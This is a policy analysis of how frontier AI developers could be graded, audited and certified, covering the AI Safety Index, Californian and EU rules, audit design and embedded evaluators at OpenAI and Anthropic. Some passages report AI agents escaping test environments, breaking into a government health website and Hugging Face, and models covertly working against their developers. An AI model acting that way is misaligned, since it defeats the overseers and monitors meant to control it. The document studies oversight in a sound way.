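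Staff also start working towards the score. Suppose a certificate requires 60 points and a developer has 57. Its safety team could spend a month writing up procedures it already follows, which would earn the three points, or looking for weaknesses in its monitoring that no criterion covers. Without a pass mark, the team could choose whichever would reduce risk more, but it may choose the paperwork if a product launch could depend on the certificate. A developer with 20 points might do neither, because it has no realistic chance of passing.

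The developer may also make its promises less specific. If it promises to finish a demanding test before each of ten releases a year, and has a 5% chance of missing the test each time, its chance of breaking the promise at least once that year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. It can bring that chance close to zero by promising to test "regularly" instead.

### Evidence from pupils

The best-known experiment on grades and comments is reported in the psychologist Ruth Butler's *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation* (1988). She studied pupils aged about 11 from 12 classes in four Israeli schools, half from the top quarter of their class and half from the bottom quarter. In three sessions, they worked on puzzles that were not part of their lessons, some with a correct answer and some that rewarded having many ideas. Before the second and third sessions, each pupil got their previous work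 back with written comments, a grade, or both. The comments explained how well the work met criteria that the pupils already knew.

Black and Wiliam summarise the results in their review *Assessment and Classroom Learning* (1998). Pupils who received only comments scored about a third higher in the second session than in the first, and kept that gain in the third. Those who received only grades improved temporarily on one kind of task but finished below their starting scores on both kinds. Scores also fell over the three sessions for pupils who received grades with comments. Grades reduced the low achievers' interest in the tasks, while the high achievers stayed interested throughout.

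A later meta-analysis found that feedback can do harm in other ways too. Kluger and DeNisi, in *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (1996), combined 607 comparisons from 131 papers, with 23,663 observations in all. They measured each effect as

d = (average score with feedback − average score without it) / standard deviation of the scores

The mean effect of feedback was 0.41, enough to lift an average performer above about 66% of people who received no feedback. But in more than 38% of the comparisons, feedback made performance worse. Kluger and DeNisi suggest that feedback works less well the more it draws attention from the task to the self. The average effect was 0.08 when feedback threatened people's self-esteem and 0.47 when it posed little threat.

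These results carry over to companies only in part. In the experiment, the same pupil reads the comment, feels the disappointment and does the next puzzle. In a company, the chief executive may see the grade while an engineer reads the comments, and the engineer may not care what a newspaper makes of the grade. The chief executive may even respond by giving the engineer a bigger budget. Butler's pupils also had nothing to gain beyond doing well, whereas a company can win or lose customers. Her experiment gives reviewers a reason to worry that readers inside a company will stop at the grade, but studies of companies are better evidence of how a company then responds.

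### Evidence from rated companies

*How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) examines environmental ratings from KLD, an agency that advised investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible companies. When KLD began rating many more companies, Chatterji and Toffel compared those that suddenly received a poor rating with those that received a better one or none. They followed several hundred companies, using the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government.

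Companies with poor environmental ratings later improved more than the others, though this may be partly because the worst polluters had the most room to improve. The response was larger in highly regulated industries and among companies that could cut emissions cheaply. So public criticism can change what companies do, particularly if the remedy is cheap or they are already closely regulated.

Chatterji and Toffel could look at emissions, which the companies reported separately from the ratings. Nobody has a comparable figure for the risk from frontier models, so outsiders cannot check a developer's improved grade in the same way.

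A published score can mislead even when it is based on real outcomes. New York and Pennsylvania, for example, published the death rates of heart surgery patients by hospital and surgeon. Dranove and colleagues, in *Is More Information Better?* (2003), found that surgeons and hospitals responded partly by choosing healthier patients, and that sicker patients fared worse. AI developers could similarly test only the models, languages or uses in which they expect good results. Reviewers can make this harder by choosing the tests themselves.

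### A peer review that acquired sanctions

Governments have reviewed one another for decades. In the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, officials from other member governments examine a country's policy with help from OECD staff. The country answers questions, receives visitors and discusses a draft report with a committee of all the members. The OECD then usually publishes the report with its recommendations. Pagani's *Peer Review* (2002), an OECD study of the method, describes it as relying on mutual trust and never ending in sanctions. The findings may embarrass the country, but its government decides how to respond to them.

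The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules against money laundering, started with a similar method. The G7 governments founded it in 1989, and its staff work at the OECD's headquarters in Paris. In 1990 it issued forty recommendations, and its members began evaluating one another against them.

FATF then began to press members that lagged behind. In 1996 it warned banks to take special care over business with Turkey, which had not yet passed a law against money laundering. In 2000 it threatened to suspend Austria for allowing anonymous savings accounts, and Austria abolished them. That June it published a list of 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories outside its membership. The list eventually covered 23, and FATF removed the last of them in 2006.

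Today a team of officials from several countries studies a country's laws, visits for about two weeks and writes a report, which FATF's members debate before adopting it. The team rates the country's compliance with each of the forty recommendations. Since 2013 evaluators have also rated how effective the country is in 11 areas, such as prosecuting money launderers and confiscating their profits. In the round of evaluations that began that year, a "low" rating in six areas was enough to send a country to the group that recommends which countries to put on FATF's public "grey list". The country then normally had a year to improve before FATF could list it.

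FATF cannot issue fines, but banks and investors read its list. In an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Kida and Paetzold estimated that listing reduced the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Some of that may reflect other problems in the listed countries, although they tried to correct for this. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing.

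Governments thus changed their laws, which a visiting team can check fairly easily. It is less clear that they caught more criminals. In its *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022), FATF judged that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented its forty recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. But on rules for finding out who really owns a company, it found that 52% of countries had the necessary laws and only 9% were applying them effectively.

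An AI review with sanctions would probably also have its largest effect on the things reviewers can check. FATF had worked with its recommendations for a decade before it published its first blacklist, and it took another 13 years to start rating effectiveness. It also relied on banks to act on its findings. Insurers, government buyers and large business customers could act on the findings of an AI review, but they would need a result they could use and a reason to trust it.

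### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the most visible public judgement of AI developers. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence until 3 June on 37 indicators in six fields, including risk assessment, current harms and safety frameworks. Seven experts graded nine companies in each field and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute published the average grades but kept individual experts' grades confidential.

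| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

OpenAI scored 2.28, just 0.02 short of a C+ on the institute's scale, so its grade fell from the C+ it received in the previous edition. If the experts' grades count equally, a grade one step higher in every field from just one of the seven experts would have raised OpenAI's average by about 0.04, enough to keep its C+. xAI missed a passing grade by 0.05. A journalist who reports only the letter grades presents these small differences as a decline or a failure. Without each expert's grades, readers can't tell whether the experts broadly agreed.

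The index covers both adequacy and compliance. The experts judge whether a framework deals sensibly with risk, and they base the risk assessment grade on what companies have done rather than what they have promised. This is broader than SaferAI's scores, which cover only the frameworks, but a single overall grade combines a company's biological risk tests with its position on military contracts. The index is not a certificate either, because no authorised body has set a standard for companies to pass or fail.

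The grading also rewards companies for answering the institute's survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned it, and they hold the top five places. Responding is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers gave the experts extra evidence. The ranking may also reflect a greater willingness to answer among safer companies. Still, the incentive encourages companies to disclose more, while the usual worry is that grades make them secretive.

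Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta may have been responding to its earlier grade, as the polluters did to KLD's ratings, but it was also preparing for new laws, and the institute cannot separate the two causes.

### What the laws and agreements require

None of the main laws, codes and agreements in place or planned as of December 2026 certifies that a frontier model or its developer is safe.

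| Scheme | What it asks about | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Compliance with the developer's own framework and with the law's reporting rules | None |
| California's SB 813 | The risks of an AI system, so closest to adequacy | None for systems; the state designates assessors |
| California's AB 1405 | Compliance with state law | None for systems; the state registers auditors |
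| Illinois's SB 315 | Compliance, with audits from 2028 | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Compliance and adequacy | None |
| White House accord | Compliance with the accord | None |
| Proposed standards body | Not yet settled | It would certify auditors |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The Attorney General can seek penalties for violations, and whistleblowers have legal protection (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025).

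The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, presents this as a deliberate choice. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, and those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices and publish evidence about them, while public bodies verify the companies' claims. The state's technology department recommends updates to the law every year. A penalty under SB 53 is a judgement on a developer, but the evidence also helps legislators improve the law.

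SB 813 began as a certification bill. In the early versions summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have authorised private bodies to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from any that fell short. If a certified model injured somebody, the court would have presumed the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. A certificate would have given developers valuable legal protection, and a lenient certifier could have made it harder for victims to win compensation.

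By June 2026 legislators had replaced this plan with two kinds of standard for auditors to apply. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, a minimum standard would have covered compliance with state law. An advanced standard would have covered whether a system's risks were acceptable and its safeguards adequate. These closely match the distinction between compliance and adequacy, but legislators dropped them too.

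The law that Governor Newsom signed in September is much more modest. By January 2028, a state agency must set up a way to designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency will also convene working groups to identify suitable standards. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a voluntary framework, so developers do not have to hire such an organisation. Legilist's *HB 797* (2026) lists a Virginia law on independent verification organisations as enacted in April, although McNerney's office calls California's law the first of its kind in the nation.

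Newsom signed AB 1405 at the same time, which, according to CIO Dive, creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Customers could easily misread both Californian laws and take "assessed by a state-designated organisation" to mean that the state has approved a model, when it will have approved only the assessor.

Illinois modelled its law partly on California's SB 53 and will require independent audits from 2028. OpenAI wants a federal law based on those of California, New York and Illinois, with a yearly audit of whether each large developer complies with the rules and its own framework. The developer would write the framework, report on it and decide what to leave out, and Khan objects that the auditor would not check whether the public report is complete or its redactions are justified.

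Developers that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to assess at least once a year whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. They send the results to the EU's AI Office and, in most cases, must also have outside evaluators examine their riskiest models. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission can fine developers that break the Act up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

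Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the month. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have a committee of each company's board review compliance by the same date. The auditors may therefore start a month before there are minimum standards to audit against.

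Governments and legislators have proposed stronger rules. On 18 November Newsom recommended that California, rather than the companies, set baseline standards and require independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that US Senator Maria Cantwell wants auditors to confirm that developers meet federal safeguards before they release a covered model. Such an audit would work much like a certificate.

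Australia's government wants independent evaluations and a regulator that can impose significant penalties, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not published a draft law. In the Paris call for AI safety and security, six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed some independent testing and common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that it is unclear how the signatories will enforce the declaration.

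### The proposed standards body

The developers' own plan for a standards body initially gave the government a larger role. In April, Thomas (2026) proposed a federally supervised body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American brokerage firms. Google took up the idea in June. In July, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, suggested that independent technical experts review models for an industry-funded body under federal oversight. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) explains that FINRA gets its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator.

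On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies now planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that they had first wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

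The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set rules for reporting incidents, support outside testing before release and certify auditors. It would also work out how developers should fulfill their earlier voluntary promises, according to Li Jia of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. That could help give reviewers the common standard they lack. The working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself or leave that to CAISI.

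The companies have copied FINRA's industry funding but not its supervision by a public regulator. Stan reports that they have not said what powers the authority would have to enforce its rules. Members might be able to expel a company that failed an audit, but the American chemical association had the power to expel members under Responsible Care and for years never used it. Li also reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first assessments. Some people in the industry fear that the three largest laboratories could write rules that later suit them better than their rivals, making the authority a barrier to entry.

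### Whether to certify now

The argument for introducing binding tests soon is that the danger has already arrived. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that risks he had once discussed in the abstract were now "clearly here". The Assembly committee quotes his comparison with aircraft, which manufacturers cannot sell until a regulator has approved the design. He wants qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also wants the government to block or reverse the release of models that fall short of high safety standards.

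Voluntary reviews also give outsiders little power when a developer ignores them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own. She wants companies to have a duty to fix what testers find, along with agreed ways of measuring risk and clear responsibilities. Without these, she expects testing to become "a checkbox exercise". The Belfer Center's finding that most serious warnings drew no documented response gives her argument some support.

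A pass mark that applies to every developer could also ease the competitive pressure that led Anthropic to weaken its commitment to delay, because its rivals would have to wait for approval too.

The main objection to certification is that nobody has a good enough standard. Anthropic held roughly this view in 2024, when it wrote that it was not obvious what would be "appropriate or effective today" and recommended building a prototype of a testing regime to find out. Khan made a similar criticism of OpenAI's plan two years later, arguing that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI systems' ability to improve themselves, that the plan does not define "severe risk", and that the certified assessors it relies on do not yet exist. She also warned that if Congress cancels state laws before the federal system works, for a while neither will protect the public.

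A bad certificate can be worse than none. If certifiers test for the dangers they know how to measure, a model could pass while remaining dangerous in a way they missed, and its developer would have an official document to show customers and courts. The early version of SB 813 would have made this worse, because the certificate would have weakened an injured person's case against the developer.

But the aircraft comparison also shows why waiting for a complete standard is a mistake. Regulators approved aircraft long before engineers understood every way an aircraft could fail, and changed the rules after accidents. They could do this because most crashes were limited in scale and investigators could usually find the wreckage. AI regulators will have to learn more from near misses and tests, since the worst failure might be irreversible.

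The two camps disagree less about narrow claims. An auditor can already confirm that a developer ran a specific test on a specific model by a certain date, reported an incident within the legal deadline, or met an existing standard for information security. Customers could rely on a certificate that stated these facts and made no claim about overall safety. A regulator could also have the power to stop a release on evidence of serious danger, since serious danger is easier to define than the point at which a model becomes safe.

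For broader questions, Anthropic's June proposal for federal rules offers a more useful model than certification. As the Assembly committee describes it, an outside evaluator would publish a review of a developer's risk report and its redactions, much as METR has done for Anthropic. The government could require these reviews before anyone agrees on a standard for passing, and the reviews would give it reasoning to examine.

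### Separate channels for learning and judging

Aviation has a way to keep people candid when a regulator can punish them. American pilots and air traffic controllers can report their mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, generally does not use the reports to punish people, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

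AI developers could report near misses to a similar body. Suppose an agent tries to leave its test environment and a monitor stops it. Other developers would benefit from knowing how it tried, but the agent's developer may keep quiet if a regulator could use the report as grounds for a fine. After an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website, a government review recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Piper Alderman points out that the government's plan for mandatory reporting, announced on the same day, did not address limits on how officials could use the reports.

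Reports are harder to anonymize in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but a description of an unusual training method may fit only one of a handful of developers. The body receiving the reports would sometimes have to withhold technical details or wait until several companies had encountered the same problem.

A reviewer can also give advice first and leave the judgement for later. She might comment on a draft in March, let the developer make changes, and have a different team judge the final version in June. Butler's results are a reason to send the comments without a grade, because pupils who received both did no better than those who received only a grade. The June team should see the final version and the evidence for it, but not the developer's early admissions of faults it has since fixed.

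That exception is difficult to apply. If the March reviewer finds that a model already in use can help someone make a biological weapon, she can't keep the finding in the advisory channel until June. The rules should state beforehand which dangers she must report, to whom and how quickly. American nuclear reviewers already make such an exception when a utility fails to report a breach of the rules. Adding more dangers to the list gives the public more protection if the developer fails to act, but it protects candour less.

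## Who reviews, what they may see and who pays

A reviewer who advises a developer has to understand its work well. If customers or governments rely on her judgement, they also need to know that she was free to reach an unwelcome conclusion and publish it. Her understanding and her freedom depend on terms that she and the developer usually settle before she starts, such as which records she may read, whom she may question, who pays her and who can change her report.

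These terms limit what a reviewer can honestly claim and how far readers will believe her. If she has seen every test result but needs the developer's goodwill to see future ones, readers may wonder whether she has told them everything she knows.

### Who could do the work

Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of firm that could check whether a developer follows its framework.

| Kind of firm | Knowledge of AI | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling secrets |
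|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) audit the accounts of nearly all large companies. They have checked many kinds of company against many kinds of rule, but may know very little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models best, but in 2025 had no experience of compliance reviews. AI audit firms mostly examine products that other companies build on top of a model, so they may miss problems in how the developer trains the model.

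Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest that several firms share a review. Accountants could check whether the right people approved a safety test, and evaluators could judge whether the test could have found a dangerous ability. A developer could hire the two separately or let one subcontract the other. But when several firms share the work, it may be unclear which is responsible for a mistake.

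The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and one of the institutions where they worked, METR, is an evaluation firm. The high marks for such firms may well be right, but the connection is a possible source of bias.

### What each kind of evidence can support

Homewood and colleagues sort a reviewer's evidence into four kinds. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describes how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence, such as internal reports and approval emails, records how it carries out those intentions. Operational evidence comes from watching people work and talking to them. Technical evidence comes from the models, test results, logs and monitoring systems.

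Suppose a framework requires a test of 600 questions about biological weapons before every release. The organisation chart names the team responsible, and according to an internal report, the team ran the test on 4 May. In an interview, an engineer mentions that the launch was close and the team asked only half the questions. The logs confirm this. A reviewer who had seen only the chart and the report would have found that the developer complied.

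| Evidence | What the reviewer could conclude | What she still could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The company has made a team responsible for the test | Whether the team ran it |
| Procedural | The company has a record of the test | Whether the record is accurate |
| Operational | Staff describe or demonstrate how they run the test | Whether this model's result is correct |
| Technical | This model received these questions and gave these answers | Whether the test would catch a dangerous model |

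Reviewers need more than access to answer the last of these questions, which is about adequacy. Even with every log, a reviewer needs to know enough biology to judge whether the test questions are hard enough.

It also matters who picks the records. Suppose a developer made 100 safety decisions in a year and broke its rules in five of them. If the reviewer examines ten decisions at random, the chance that she misses all five lapses is

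(90/100) × (89/99) × (88/98) × (87/97) × (86/96) ≈ 0.58

She would have to examine 45 decisions to bring that chance below 5%. If the developer chooses the ten decisions, she may find nothing, however careless the developer has been.

Developers have reason to limit access, because a reviewer who holds their secrets can leak them or have them stolen. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A developer can reduce this risk by logging which files a reviewer opens, or by having the reviewer read the most sensitive ones in a secure room.

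### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which would give readers a short way to tell a quick check from a deep one. At a higher level, an auditor can be more confident in her conclusion.

An AAL-1 audit offers "limited assurance" and typically takes a few weeks. The auditor examines one system, mostly by sending questions to several versions of the model, and sees a little private information about that system and the decisions around it. She might conclude that those versions did not show a certain ability in her tests.

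AAL-2 takes months at least and also covers the company's wider practices. The auditor sees some of the system's internal workings, reads internal documents such as unredacted safety cases, interviews staff from several departments and monitors some things continuously. She could reasonably conclude that the company's practices over those months were as it had described them.

At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors would understand all of the company's systems, computing hardware and governance, and would check continuously for active deception. The institute calls this "treaty-grade" because rival governments might need that much evidence before they trusted each other's developers. An AAL-1 auditor, by contrast, mostly has to trust that the developer has provided the right model and left out nothing important. METR's assurance checklist at least turns those assumptions into written questions.

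The levels measure confidence in a finding, so a very thorough audit may give high assurance that a model is dangerous. If a developer advertised "AAL-2" without the auditor's conclusion, customers would learn how thorough the audit was but not what the auditor found.

### Three versions of a compliance review

Homewood and colleagues combine their choices into three packages of increasing ambition.

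| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | Big Four firm and experts in the field |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, with staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Yardstick | The framework as written | A light set of controls | A full set of controls |
| Disclosure | The company announces the review | The public gets the overall result and key outsiders get a private summary | The public gets a summary and key outsiders get detailed results |
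| Response to breaches | No delay | The company delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | The company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version is cheap and puts few secrets at risk. But the reviewers would be accountants who know little about frontier AI. They would read organisation charts, and the developer would then announce that the review had taken place. Even a clean result would support only the claim that the company is organised, on paper, to follow its framework.

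Greater disclosure gives outsiders more assurance and the company more reason to fix its faults, but it may also make staff and managers more guarded. Nuclear plants may announce that the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) has reviewed them, but they keep the results confidential.

Even in the comprehensive version, the company delays certain actions only for breaches in key areas. This makes sense for small lapses, such as the round of tests that Anthropic finished three days late. But a company that chooses the key areas after seeing the findings can excuse itself from any delay, so it should publish the list beforehand.

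A yearly review may also come at the wrong time, since developers can release several models within a year. Homewood and colleagues mention reviews triggered by an event as another option. If a model crossing a capability threshold triggered the review, it would take place when safeguards mattered most, and the developer could not schedule it for a quiet month.

### Who pays, and the auditors of Gujarat

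In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. It acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Losing one client would do little harm to a firm of Accenture's size, but a small evaluation firm might get much of its income from a single developer. Homewood and colleagues point out that auditors also want to protect their reputations, which gives them a reason to be strict.

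Payment is only one source of conflicts of interest. A firm that reviews a developer may also want to sell it consulting or model testing. A reviewer who helped write a framework also has a conflict if she later scores it, because a low score would reflect badly on her own advice.

A two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence of how much payment matters. Factories there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results.

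The researchers chose some plants at random for a new system and kept the old one for the rest. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant could not punish an unfavorable report by refusing to pay or hiring somebody else. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

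Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Under the changed system, auditors reported more truthfully, and a much smaller share of the plants they audited falsely passed. The audited plants then reduced their pollution. A plant that cannot buy a favorable report has more reason to pollute less, at least where a regulator may act on an unfavorable one.

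### What AI developers could copy

The experiment changed several conditions at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The conditions also differ in how well they would suit AI, which has a handful of frontier developers and few qualified reviewers.

A central pool would be the easiest funding model to copy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, because the philanthropic money that has supported evaluators so far is unpredictable and insufficient. The Frontier Model Forum would convene its founding members and provide the first money. No single developer could then stop paying a reviewer who had embarrassed it. But the Forum's members are the companies under review, and together they could shrink the budget or appoint lenient managers. They would have less control if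 they committed their contributions several years ahead and let outsiders run the fund.

Random assignment is harder. Trained auditors in Gujarat could measure a chimney's emissions about equally well, but perhaps only two teams can judge a particular biological risk, and one of them may have helped design the developer's test. The fund could still choose at random among qualified teams with no conflict of interest. If only one such team is left, the fund or the developer's board could appoint it, so that the managers under review do not choose their own reviewer.

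Repeating a measurement requires only a second team and a record of what the first team did. The developer would have to keep the exact version of the model, the questions and the settings, since a later version may behave differently. The second team could then rerun part of the test without telling the first team in advance which part.

Paying for accuracy works only if someone can later establish the truth. A second team can check whether a model answered 70% of the questions correctly, but nobody can check in the same way whether the risk of a catastrophe was "very low".

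### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months, usually with access that outsiders do not get. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to accept them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and is in early talks with several other organisations.

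Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see this material and share reasoned conclusions with the public. It also wants evaluators to be independent of the company they evaluate and hold no equity in it. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published in the online journal Just Security, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. Anthropic chose these evaluators and gives them access voluntarily, so oversight depends heavily on what they are allowed to do if Anthropic dislikes their findings.

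More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had addressed that problem in September, when they signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want developers to give evaluators the same access as senior staff doing the same kind of risk assessment, and to let them speak directly to the board. They say evaluators should control their own reports, take no payment that depends on their findings, and keep their funding and legal protection even if their conclusions are unflattering. They also want several organisations to evaluate each developer and report where they disagree. The Forum is an industry group whose members would gain work from more embedding, but its conditions restrict them too. It has also published AEF-1, a standard for the terms of an evaluation, which METR, SecureBio and the nonprofit research group Transluce were among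 the first to use.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors. Each has a defined subject.

| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
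| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, without payment |

Transluce's pilot with OpenAI shows how the terms of access and publication can limit different claims. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and the models' unedited reasoning. They may ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers can see at least some of the gaps in access.

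However, Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. If it found that one of these had deceived its testers, it could not say so in the public report. Readers therefore could not treat a reassuring report as evidence about OpenAI's internal-only models, which may be its most capable. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them but does not have to tell anyone.

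OpenAI may also ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information". The AI Evaluator Forum would allow redactions only to protect specific interests such as security, privacy and trade secrets, and only for a limited time. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so OpenAI's wording lets it request many more redactions. OpenAI has accepted a narrower rule for Apollo, which says that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

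Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. He also quotes a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour. OpenAI describes the pilots as a first phase and intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027.

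Some of the assessors also have earlier ties to OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work in which Apollo stress-tested OpenAI's methods for preventing models from scheming. That experience should help Apollo find problems quickly, but it may now have to judge methods it helped to refine. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than outside assessment. Its findings may be very useful to OpenAI's researchers, but they would give outsiders less assurance than a report from a body with no such history.

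### What employees will tell a reviewer

Documents rarely record that a team was tired, rushed or unconvinced, so reviewers need employees who will talk. According to Homewood and colleagues, employees may stay silent because they fear retaliation, expect nothing to change or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. They may also keep quiet together if they all gain from a release or from a rise in the company's value.

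There is also a legal reason. A review showing that a company knew of a possible harm and did not respond properly may help prove negligence in court. OpenAI's staff have to take that seriously. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November. The state's Attorney General cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", including one that summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

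The rules for OpenAI's assessors make some of these conversations harder. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance may approach Apollo's team, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who wants to complain about her manager will probably not want the company to know first. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, adds that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

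Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it lets the company decline to confirm an awkward fact. Apollo may then report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. It also says that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen them over time.

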